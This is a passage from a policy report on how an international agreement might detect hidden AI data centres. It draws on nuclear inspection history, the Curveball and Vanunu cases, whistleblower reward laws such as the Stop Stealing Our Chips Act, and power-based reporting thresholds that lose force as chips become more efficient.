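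A simple calculation shows why the state's control over access matters. Suppose a secret project employed 50 of the 5,000 leading researchers, and inspectors interviewed 300 of the 5,000 at random. The chance of interviewing at least one member of the project would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one member in ten would reveal the project, deliberately or by accident, the chance of learning about it would fall to about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If the state kept all 50 away from the interviews, the chance would be zero. Inspectors would then have to notice that 50 people were always unavailable, which is the best reason to combine interviews with a list of who works where.

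Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hope to detect secret data centres, and they recommend interviews mainly for checking what states say about known activities. So the two reports disagree less than they first appear to, and neither suggests that interviews alone would expose a site that a determined government wanted to hide.

### How long weapons programmes stayed secret

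*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest comparison between nuclear inspections and AI agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear facilities that states declare. Its basic agreements were not designed to find undeclared facilities, and under them it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Baker identifies four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four cases. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies combine spies with satellites, intercepted messages and trade data, so the findings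 can't be credited to human sources alone.

The next table covers six cases in which human sources or suppliers played a part, or may have. The starting dates are approximate.

| Programme or site | Work began | Exposed | Delay | What exposed it | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector | A second defector and Russia's admission |
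| Iraqi uranium enrichment with magnets | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector | Inspectors' photographs of the equipment |
| Libyan uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | Reportedly a recruited supplier | A seized shipment and Libya's admission |
| Al Hakam, an Iraqi biological weapons plant | 1988 | 1995 | 7 years | Supplier records, then a defector | Iraq's admissions and documents |
| Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant | 2001 | 2002 | 1–2 years | An exile group, perhaps after a US tip | An IAEA visit |
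| Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant | 2006–2007 | 2009 | 2–3 years | Western intelligence | An IAEA inspection |

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. The group usually gets the credit, but Baker sees a compelling argument that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site. If so, the best-known success of an outside group's sources was partly a government's success. The plant came to light within two years, but Iran had started its centrifuge programme in 1985 and kept it secret for about 17 years.

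Iran's next secret enrichment plant was Fordow, built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran had declared it to the IAEA, reportedly only because it had learned that Western agencies knew. Inspectors visited the following month and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of them installed. The three governments have never published how much they learned from people and how much from satellites. Iran said work began in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction in 2006 and some activity between 2002 and 2004. Counting from 2002, the delay before the announcement would be about seven years.

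The Iraqi biological plant is probably the most relevant case for AI, because inspectors had found the building but didn't know what it was for. They visited the plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, and Iraq told them the plant made animal feed. Suspicion grew when records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, so this was nearly 200 years' supply. Iraq could not account for the growth medium, and in July 1995 it admitted it had produced biological agents.

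Iraq still denied having put its biological agents into weapons. The next month, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then admitted that they had filled bombs and missile warheads, and they led inspectors to a farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. They did this before the inspectors had interviewed Kamel, because they feared what he might say. The inspectors already had the supplier records, without which they would have known much less about what to ask.

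The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that large secrets do not always leak quickly. Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees, ran much of the programme under the cover of civilian medical research. Western governments had long suspected that the programme existed, but they learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully divided state project involves many people who could disclose it. That is true, but in this case it took 16 years for one of them to defect and do so.

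Libya's nuclear weapons programme shows the value of a source among the suppliers. Libya was buying centrifuge parts from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the CIA had reportedly recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for it. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up the programme two months later. A recruited chip broker could play the same role and might know about several buyers at once.

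In four of the six cases, the secret lasted seven years or more. The true average could be longer, because nobody can include a programme that is still hidden. It could also be shorter, since an agency may know about a site for years before any government says so. Baker gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States that build a bomb often want others to know about it, and new leaders may reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons apply less to an AI site, whose owner might gain most by using it quietly.

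### False reports and misread silence

The most damaging false report came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. After arriving in Germany in 1999 and seeking asylum, he told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed about 100 reports to the United States but didn't let American officers question him directly. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war.

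Three days later, UN inspectors searched the warehouse where Curveball said the trucks had gone in and out. A wall blocked the route he had described, and their samples contained no trace of biological agents. Satellite images from 2001 had already shown the wall, but analysts had explained it away. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made up the story.

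Powell had said that several sources supported the claim. American military intelligence had labelled one of the others a fabricator in May 2002, but its warning did not reach the analysts who were using his reports. Besides believing one man's lie, officials counted an unreliable source as corroboration, never met the main source and set aside physical evidence that contradicted him. Any promise of asylum or money to people who report hidden AI sites would also attract some false stories, so investigators would need the independent checks that were missing in this case.

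Governments can also misuse a source who tells the truth. Kamel told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In the years before the war, American and British leaders often cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things from inspectors, but seldom mentioned this claim. Post-war investigators concluded that he had been largely right.

Inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war also sought interviews under the conditions that worry Harack and colleagues. The Security Council had given them the right to question anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. By early March 2003 they had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council it was hard to ensure that people inside Iraq could speak without undue influence.

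Iraq had no weapons stockpiles, but many outsiders took the refusals as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Scientists had good reason to fear a private meeting with foreigners, regardless of what they knew. An engineer's refusal to talk about an AI site would be similarly ambiguous, especially if the engineer had signed a confidentiality agreement or worked for the military.

Even a cooperative state will find it hard to prove that it is hiding nothing. Besides their basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA, many states have signed a second one that gives the agency wider access, including the right to visit undeclared places. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had any undeclared nuclear material or activities. Most of those 60 were probably complying, but no number of interviews or visits to known sites could quickly show that nothing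 was hidden elsewhere.

### How well the comparison fits AI

A source's report about an AI site is hard to confirm unless it comes while the chips are still there or includes something that inspectors can check later, such as photographs or serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of past work, because uranium leaves particles that a cloth wiped across a surface can pick up long after the work has stopped. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them. AI chips leave no such residue. If the owner removed them before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find a large power supply and cooling equipment, which any data centre has.

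A secret nuclear plant is also suspicious in itself, because states rarely have a peaceful reason to hide one, whereas a data centre with no sign outside may belong to a bank. AI sites are more like Al Hakam, which could have been an animal feed plant. An agreement that required owners to declare all large groups of chips would remove much of this difficulty. A technician would then need to know only that the chips were there, and investigators could check the address against the official list. Without such a rule, investigators would also need someone who knew what the chips were doing.

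A secret AI project depends on products that few companies can make. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than that for uranium, so a source at one supplier could know about a large share of the market. But a suspicious chip order would be harder to recognise than an order for nearly 200 years' supply of growth medium, because thousands of companies have ordinary reasons to buy AI chips.

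Records and people can still expose each other's mistakes. After Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, the IAEA asked about large purchases of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria replied that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms. But according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing, so the IAEA could disprove the explanation. Similarly, if an operator claimed that a shipment of AI servers was for a hospital, an inspector with the invoice could ask to see the servers there.

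The greatest difference is how much time investigators have. According to Baker, the nuclear programmes that escaped the IAEA's basic inspections were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, even though some had been secret for years. Building a bomb takes long enough that a late report can still be useful. But Scher and colleagues calculate that a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a training run banned by their draft in less than twelve days, on assumptions they call realistic but optimistic.

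A late report about an AI site would still have some value, because the owner would probably want to reuse the chips and inspectors could prevent later runs. A builder or vendor could also report the site before it opened, because construction and delivery take months. But if the first source came forward a month after a site of this size started work, the first banned run could already be over.

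## Will insiders report a hidden facility?

A whistleblower comes forward without an investigator having to find and recruit them. This helps in the search for hidden AI sites, because an agency that doesn't know a site exists can't identify the people who work there. But the insider has to realise that something is illegal, know which authority to tell, and expect protection or a reward that makes the risk worthwhile. Officials then have to believe the report and act on it.

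### Who would recognise a violation?

A technician who services the cooling in a hall full of Nvidia servers has usually seen nothing illegal. The United States has no general requirement to declare AI chips, and its export rules depend on who buys the chips, where they go and who uses them. In a Malaysian data centre with 1,000 H100s, the technician would see the same racks whether the tenant was a Malaysian bank or a company with a Chinese parent. The site could be entirely lawful with the bank as tenant, but would need an American licence under the rule of November 2026 if the tenant had a Chinese parent.

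Smuggling is easier to recognise while it is happening. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case give figures for only a few weeks, and the alleged shipments in those weeks come to about 2,000 servers if each held eight chips. Packers who put that many servers into unmarked boxes, or anyone who saw the replicas in the rented warehouse, could have suspected something without knowing export law. But a packer may know only the next address on the route, and so could expose the smuggling without being able to name the data centre that receives the servers.

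An agreement like the MIRI draft would make violations easier to recognise, but only if technicians could see the list of declared sites. Governments might prefer to keep the list secret to protect the sites from spies and saboteurs. A technician could still report an address for officials to check, but would be taking a risk without knowing whether the site was undeclared.

Insiders also need to know where to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security already accepts tips about export violations, but a technician in Johor, Malaysia, may never have heard of it and has no obvious reason to think that a local server hall concerns an American agency.

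### What the SEC pays, and for how many tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-documented reward programme. If a whistleblower's information leads to a case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The SEC's *Office of the Whistleblower Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards of more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million.

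The table combines that report with figures for earlier years from law firm Carlton Fields' analysis *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the National Law Review and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips from the two most frequent senders | Tips from everyone else | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 | $600 million |
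| 2024 | 24,980 | 14,000 | 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | $60 million |

In 2025, the SEC received about 310 tips for every person it paid, not counting tips from the two frequent senders. Unpaid tips can still be useful, since awards come years after the tips that earned them and small cases don't qualify. The SEC credits one whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions, identifying key witnesses and saving its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case by the time of its decision.

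Even an insider who gives good information can't count on being paid. In 2025, the SEC issued final orders denying awards to 275 people. It denies claims for several reasons, including that its staff never used the information or had already asked for it. The total awarded each year also fell by 90% in two years, while the number of tips rose. Still, the programme has persuaded many people to come forward, and by the end of fiscal 2023 the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 of them.

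In 2025, the SEC reduced four whistleblower awards because the recipient had participated in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because the recipient had waited too long to report. Paying people who took part in the wrongdoing is unattractive, but in a smuggling ring they may be the only ones who know where the chips went.

The SEC's programme covers securities law, so it would apply to a hidden AI site only incidentally, for instance if a listed company had misled investors about illegal chip sales. The US Treasury's programme is more relevant because it pays for information about money laundering and, since Congress widened it in 2022, breaches of sanctions. But it doesn't cover the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the chip controls, so an export violation alone doesn't qualify. The Treasury can also pay for "related actions" that other agencies bring based on the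 same information. A tip about smuggled chips might therefore earn an award if the case also involved a sanctioned company or a bank that broke money-laundering rules, though a technician is unlikely to know about either.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill before Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to create a reward programme specifically for reporting export violations. The Commerce Department would run it through the Bureau of Industry and Security.

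The bill does not appear to have become law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it on 10 April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The full Senate passed the Senate version without opposition on 20 May. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning it was waiting there and had not gone to a committee.

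In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not among the three that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the House passes it or leaders add it to another bill.

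| Subject | What the Senate's text provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any individual of any nationality, alone or with others | Excludes people on US sanctions and export blacklists, and federal employees doing their jobs |
| What counts | Information from the person's own knowledge or analysis that the department doesn't already have | The person must volunteer it before any official asks |
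| How to report | A secure website, or anonymously, including through a lawyer | The department may require a name before it pays |
| Response | A decision within 60 days on whether the report is credible, and updates at least every 90 days | Updates can leave out whether an investigation exists |
| Reward | 10–30% of the fine collected, with no minimum fine | The department "may" pay, whereas the SEC must |
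| Retaliation | A right to sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs | Covers employment only |

The bill defines whistleblowers broadly. It excludes blacklisted individuals but not everyone who works for a blacklisted company, so an engineer at a blacklisted Chinese firm could in principle claim a reward. An outsider who worked out from permits and tenders that a site held smuggled chips could also claim one, because "analysis" counts as well as knowledge. People who took part in the smuggling aren't excluded, and the bill has no rule for reducing their awards. But it doesn't protect them from prosecution, so a reseller who confessed might be criminally charged even if they received a reward.

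Compliance staff and auditors generally can't receive an award for what they learn through that work until 120 days after they have reported it inside the company. They don't have to wait if, for example, they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, so an auditor who discovered that the servers in a warehouse were replicas could probably report at once.

The rewards could be large even for a small site. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction. Hao Global's first order in the Operation Gatekeeper case cost $10.8 million, so the maximum penalty would be $21.6 million and the award between $2.2 million and $6.5 million. For 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft would allow outside a declared site, the award would be $100,000 to $300,000 by the same calculation, which could still be more than a technician earns in a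 year. But actual fines are often far below the maximum, and the award depends on what officials collect, which may be nothing if the violator is a front company with no assets in the United States.

An inconsistency in the drafting makes this worse. One clause sets up the programme to reward information that leads to either a fine or the forfeiture of property, but the clause on awards mentions only fines and calculates the award from the fine collected. If a tip led officials to a hidden site and they seized every chip in it but collected no fine, the whistleblower might get nothing. The department could perhaps fix this in its regulations, but a lawyer advising a technician who was considering a report would have to mention the risk.

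The protection against retaliation works mainly inside the United States. An employee there would have six years to sue, or three years from learning the key facts if that is later, but no more than ten years in total. An American court can order a company in Texas to rehire an electrician, but it has little power over a contractor in Johor. Even in Texas, the remedy comes after the electrician has lost the job. The bill also has no clause about confidentiality agreements. Many data centre workers sign them and may wrongly believe that they forbid reporting a crime.

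Confidentiality is also limited. The department must normally protect information that could identify a whistleblower, but it may have to disclose it to a defendant once a case becomes public, and it may share it with foreign police if they give assurances it considers appropriate. Sharing it is riskier for the whistleblower if those police work for a government that wants the chips to stay where they are.

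### Laws that protect AI developers' staff

Several newer laws protect people who report dangers at AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to a manager or to state or federal authorities. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. It applies only to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft. A secret project could therefore far exceed the draft's limit and still be too small for SB 53 to apply.

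The law's drafters had in mind a safety researcher who sees managers ignoring a danger at a well-known company whose location is already public. An electrician at an unmarked building in California would have to rely instead on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a suspected crime to a government agency but pays no reward.

The European Union's protection reaches more people. In November 2025 its AI Office opened an online channel where people can anonymously report breaches of the EU's AI Act in any official EU language. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches, including the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. But the Act regulates AI models and systems, and doesn't require anyone to declare chips. A hidden site is relevant to the Act only if its owner uses it for something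 the Act covers. For example, a developer has to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but someone who helped build the site would rarely know that such a model existed.

| Law | Builder or technician | Reseller | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| EU channel and directive | Protection, if the report concerns a breach of the AI Act | Probably the same | Unclear |
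| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, if it passes | Possible reward, and protection from an American employer | Possible reward, even for a participant | Possible reward, but no protection against losing the tenant |

The landlord is the most interesting of the three, because a landlord knows the address, the tenant and the electricity bill. These laws offer little to a landlord, whose main risk is being left with an empty building. A reward might make up for the lost rent, but only if the tenant had broken an export law and later paid a fine.

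### Will anyone act on the report?

Officials also have to sort good reports from bad ones. Two people sent about 44% of all the tips the SEC received in 2025. The Senate's bill would let the Commerce Department ban anyone who repeatedly sends reports it finds not credible, but officials can't easily ban someone who reports anonymously. They could discourage false claims by requiring evidence, and the bill requires anyone who wants an award to submit the information under penalty of perjury. That requirement won't deter a competitor or an angry former employee who wants to cause trouble for the company and isn't seeking an award.

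A tip about a site should be easier to check than one about fraud, because satellite images or power records may show within a day whether there is a data centre at the address. Establishing whose chips are inside and whether they are legal takes longer, and outside the United States, American inspectors usually need the host government's cooperation.

Speed matters more for reports of hidden facilities than in most fraud cases. Under the bill, officials would have up to 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and then an unspecified "reasonable" time to investigate. On the optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete five banned training runs in those 60 days. The deadline suits smuggling investigations, because smuggled chips remain worth finding for years, but an agreement that limited training would need a much faster response.

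The recent investigation of Megaspeed gives reason to doubt that more information always leads to more enforcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Nvidia has argued it had the department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

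Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites unnamed people on how the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would receive tips under the bill, handled the investigation. After Nvidia's general counsel called the senior official in charge of export controls, staff had to send any request to Nvidia through that official or get his approval. Managers also told staff not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked the bureau to pause its work on the case, and the same people say the bureau has made no progress since.

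The bureau says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at a record level. Nobody has shown that the call caused the restrictions, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back while they build a criminal case. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations so far. Still, if the account is right, officials had identified a suspect but were not free to pursue it. Another tip from inside Megaspeed would have helped only if it had given prosecutors something they could use, such as the address of the missing chips.

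### Is a reward programme worth having?

Supporters present the bill as a way to enforce existing rules. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, written for an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, describes it as a crackdown on a growing smuggling trade. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) argues that rewards for insiders have worked in other fields. The firm represents whistleblowers and would gain clients, but the SEC's record supports its claim.

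Cost is a good argument for the bill, because violators' fines would pay for the awards and eventually for the staff who read the tips. But until a whistleblower's case produced a fine, the bureau would have to pay for everything from its existing budget. If tips arrived at even a tenth of the SEC's rate, excluding the two frequent senders, officials would have to judge about 1,500 a year, each within 60 days. If the bureau had too few staff to read them, insiders would have taken risks for nothing.

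The better argument is that whistleblowers can report chips already sold. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a way to track their location or inventory. As Eastland describes it, the requirement seems to apply to future exports, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already. A technician who works beside those chips can report them whatever their age, even if someone has removed their labels.

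However, nobody has tested such a programme on AI sites. The SEC's whistleblowers mostly report misconduct inside companies whose existence and address are public. Money would probably also bring in people who know about hidden chips, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

### Private violators and state projects

Insider reports are easiest to get when the violator is private and operates in a country that enforces the rules. The owner needs builders, suppliers and technicians who owe it no particular loyalty and can change jobs. If the owner has assets, officials can collect a fine and pay an award from it. Some smugglers have already talked to journalists, so a programme that offered them millions would probably bring in some reports that officials would otherwise never receive. A ring whose members all shared in the profits might keep its secret for longer.

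Many real cases fall between the private and the public. A Chinese company that runs smuggled H100s may be breaking American law but not Chinese law. Its staff have no local authority to report to, because the Chinese government doesn't regard the chips as a problem. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover data that bears on national security, so an engineer who sent details of the site to Washington could face prosecution as a spy. Under the Senate's bill, the engineer could submit a report and might be paid for it, but the bill couldn't protect the engineer inside China, and relatives who stayed behind would be at risk even after the engineer left.

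Insiders are least likely to report a secret state project. The government can vet the staff, classify the work and imprison anyone who discloses it, and no foreign agency can collect a fine from it. Democracies have this problem too. An American who revealed a classified American data centre to a treaty body could go to prison, and the Senate's bill would not help because it deals with export violations by others. An agreement could require its members to let their citizens report violations to an international body, but a government willing to break the agreement's main rule would probably not honour that requirement either.

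Israel's treatment of Mordechai Vanunu shows how a democracy may respond to a whistleblower. Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear plant near Dimona, gave photographs of its interior to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. Foreign governments had known about the site for more than 25 years, but his evidence showed what was inside, including equipment for separating plutonium, and led experts to raise their estimates of Israel's arsenal. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The newspaper published his account almost a year after he left the plant, which had by then been producing plutonium for about two decades.

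## Why do these sources yield less as facilities shrink?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that less information is available about smaller facilities because they employ fewer people and attract less public attention, though they give no figures for either. Vanunu was one of many people who worked at a large plant, whereas a site with 100 H100-equivalents may have no permanent staff. Such a site also needs fewer permits and smaller purchases. Public records cover only facilities above a size set by law, while sales records and human sources become less useful gradually as facilities shrink.

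### Where reporting duties begin

Most reporting duties apply only above a fixed size, so a site just below it can lawfully file no report. The European Commission requires reports from operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Assuming 1 kW per H100-equivalent, that threshold is about 500 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

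Each report includes the site's name, location, and owner or operator, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. The duty covers companies' own data centres as well as those that rent out space. According to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, operators in Ireland already have to report, although the country was still writing the related directive into national law.

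Officials should therefore have an address for most European sites of this size whose owners obey the law. Outsiders will learn less because, according to the European Commission, the EU-wide database holds the information in aggregated form. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so a government's own secret site could lawfully go unreported at any size.

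China reviews the energy use of new investment projects. Under 2023 rules from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, a project is small if it uses less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent and less than 5 million kWh of electricity a year. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission uses the same limits and doesn't require a separate energy report for small projects or for any project that involves state secrets. A data centre would reach the electricity limit first, since 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent is about 8.1 million kWh. Five million kWh a year is a constant 571 kW, enough for about 440 H100-equivalents and their cooling.

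China's new national measure on energy conservation reviews took effect on 1 September 2025. Developers can't start building until they have passed the review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Shaanxi Province's detailed rules under the measure also deal with projects that consist only of buying equipment, so filling an existing building with servers could need a review too.

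The United States has no single engine size above which an air permit is required. The Santa Barbara County Air Pollution Control District in California exempts engines rated below 50 horsepower, or about 37 kW, which is a size that could back up roughly 30 H100-equivalents. The district uses the manufacturer's original rating, so an owner can't avoid the permit by limiting a larger engine's output.

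Other thresholds determine which type of permit a site needs. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality offers a standard permit for emergency engines only to sites with a combined rating of up to 3,000 horsepower (2.2 MW). The Virginia Administrative Code's *Emergency Generator General Permit* sets a limit of 6,906 kW for one class of diesel generators in areas that meet air-quality standards. A standard permit probably contains less detail about a site than one that officials write for that site.

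Rules for large electricity customers start at much higher power levels. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to new customers that need at least 75 MW, although the state's regulator may set a lower threshold. These customers must tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar request for electric service they have made elsewhere in Texas.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate H100-equivalents | What happens at the threshold |
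|---|---|---|---|
| Texas large-load law | 75 MW of demand | 58,000 | The customer has to disclose more to the utility |
| Virginia standard permit | 6.9 MW of generators | 5,300 | Larger sites can't use this permit |
| Oregon standard permit | 2.2 MW of generators | 1,700 | Larger sites can't use this permit |
| EU reporting duty | 500 kW of IT power | 500 | The operator has to report the site |
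| China's energy review | 5 million kWh a year | 440 | The developer has to submit an energy report |
| Santa Barbara air permit | 37 kW per engine | 30 | The owner needs a permit, unless another exemption applies |

The conversions assume an overhead of 1.3, except for the EU's threshold, which already refers to IT power. The generator conversions also assume that the owner installs enough generators to run the whole site. If the chips were H100s at 1.45 kW each, every figure in the third column would be about a third lower.

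A lower threshold produces more records, but each one is weaker evidence of a data centre. A 37 kW generator could belong to a clinic or a petrol station. Even a complete list of data centres becomes harder to search as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The figure for those above 10 MW is probably an undercount.

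If officials checked the records of every data centre above 10 MW and wrongly suspected one lawful site in 100, they would have between 3 and 13 false alarms to investigate. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would raise that to between 100 and 300, and they might still miss a site that its owner had never described as a data centre.

### More computing from the same power

Thresholds in kilowatts become weaker as chips improve, because each kilowatt supports more computing. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing capacity would then be about 4.5 times as large, but its power only 1.7 times.

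Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW to each of the site's five buildings, so the differences between them come from the chips.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.71 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
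| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. In May 2026 the land for those buildings was still empty, and Epoch AI expects them mainly because Google has cleared enough space. The figures also depend on how efficient chips will be in 2028. But even among the first three buildings, computing per kilowatt almost triples from Building 1 to Building 3.

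A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2 MW at Building 1's efficiency and about 710 kW at Building 3's, which is still enough to trigger the EU's reporting duty. At Building 5's efficiency, it would need only about 200 kW, well below both the EU and Chinese thresholds. A violator might not have chips this efficient, especially if it relied on older ones, so some sites would stay above the thresholds for longer.

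Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms also make the search harder. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to produce a dangerous capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limits to cover the same risk. Regulators can account for more efficient chips by defining thresholds in units of computing, as the Commerce Department did in its November 2026 rule, but better algorithms would still force searchers to look for smaller sites.

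### A small order among ordinary ones

Sales records work best when a few buyers account for most of the chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 attribute about 78% of the world's AI computing capacity to seven companies, so auditors could cover most of it by examining seven sets of accounts. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" category would take much more work to audit. There would be 336 owners to check if each had 10,000, and 33,600 if each had 100.

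Small orders also have a wider range of innocent explanations. A university, bank or hospital group could have an ordinary use for 100 H100-equivalents, but few organisations could explain needing 100,000. A small purchase can also be one item in a larger contract, like the four A100s that C4ADS found in an order for a communications system.

The next table shows how quickly smaller quantities become hard to notice in the totals. Since the world's stock tripled during 2025, owners added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. The last column, which extends the earlier chip registry example, gives the number of random checks inspectors would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip at a company with 5 million H100-equivalents. For simplicity, it assumes all the company's chips are equally powerful.

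| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of 2025 additions | Share of the company's stock | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 2% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 100 | 0.0007% | 0.002% | 150,000 |

Estimates based on revenue can't detect any of these quantities, because even the largest is only a tenth the size of Epoch AI's earlier error about Oracle's chips.

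A registry could work better for small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work at any cluster size because it follows individual chips. But the table suggests a practical limit, since the work grows tenfold each time the missing quantity falls to a tenth. Inspectors could probably manage 1,500 physical checks at one company, but 150,000 would be unrealistic. Automatic location checks on every chip would remove the need for sampling.

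Baker and colleagues suggest supporting custody checks with cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. They think officials could perhaps confirm the locations and owners of many chips already in use. Any chips they couldn't confirm would matter more as the limit fell, because fewer would be enough for a violation.

### How many people know?

The number of people who know about a site doesn't fall in proportion to its number of chips. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four full-time employees, plus cover for holidays. A site with one guard and one technician always present would need at least nine people, whether it had 1,000 H100-equivalents or several times as many. Below some size, the owner may decide not to keep anyone there permanently, and the regular staff could then fall to the one or two people who visit for maintenance.

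Larger buildings need larger construction crews, but a crew may not be needed if the chips go into an existing building. The number of suppliers depends on how much equipment the owner buys. Baker and colleagues also list finance, procurement and legal staff, and the officials who ordered the site, among the people who could know about an undeclared site. These people could learn about it from an invoice or a meeting without going there.

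The number of researchers depends on the project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known AI models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

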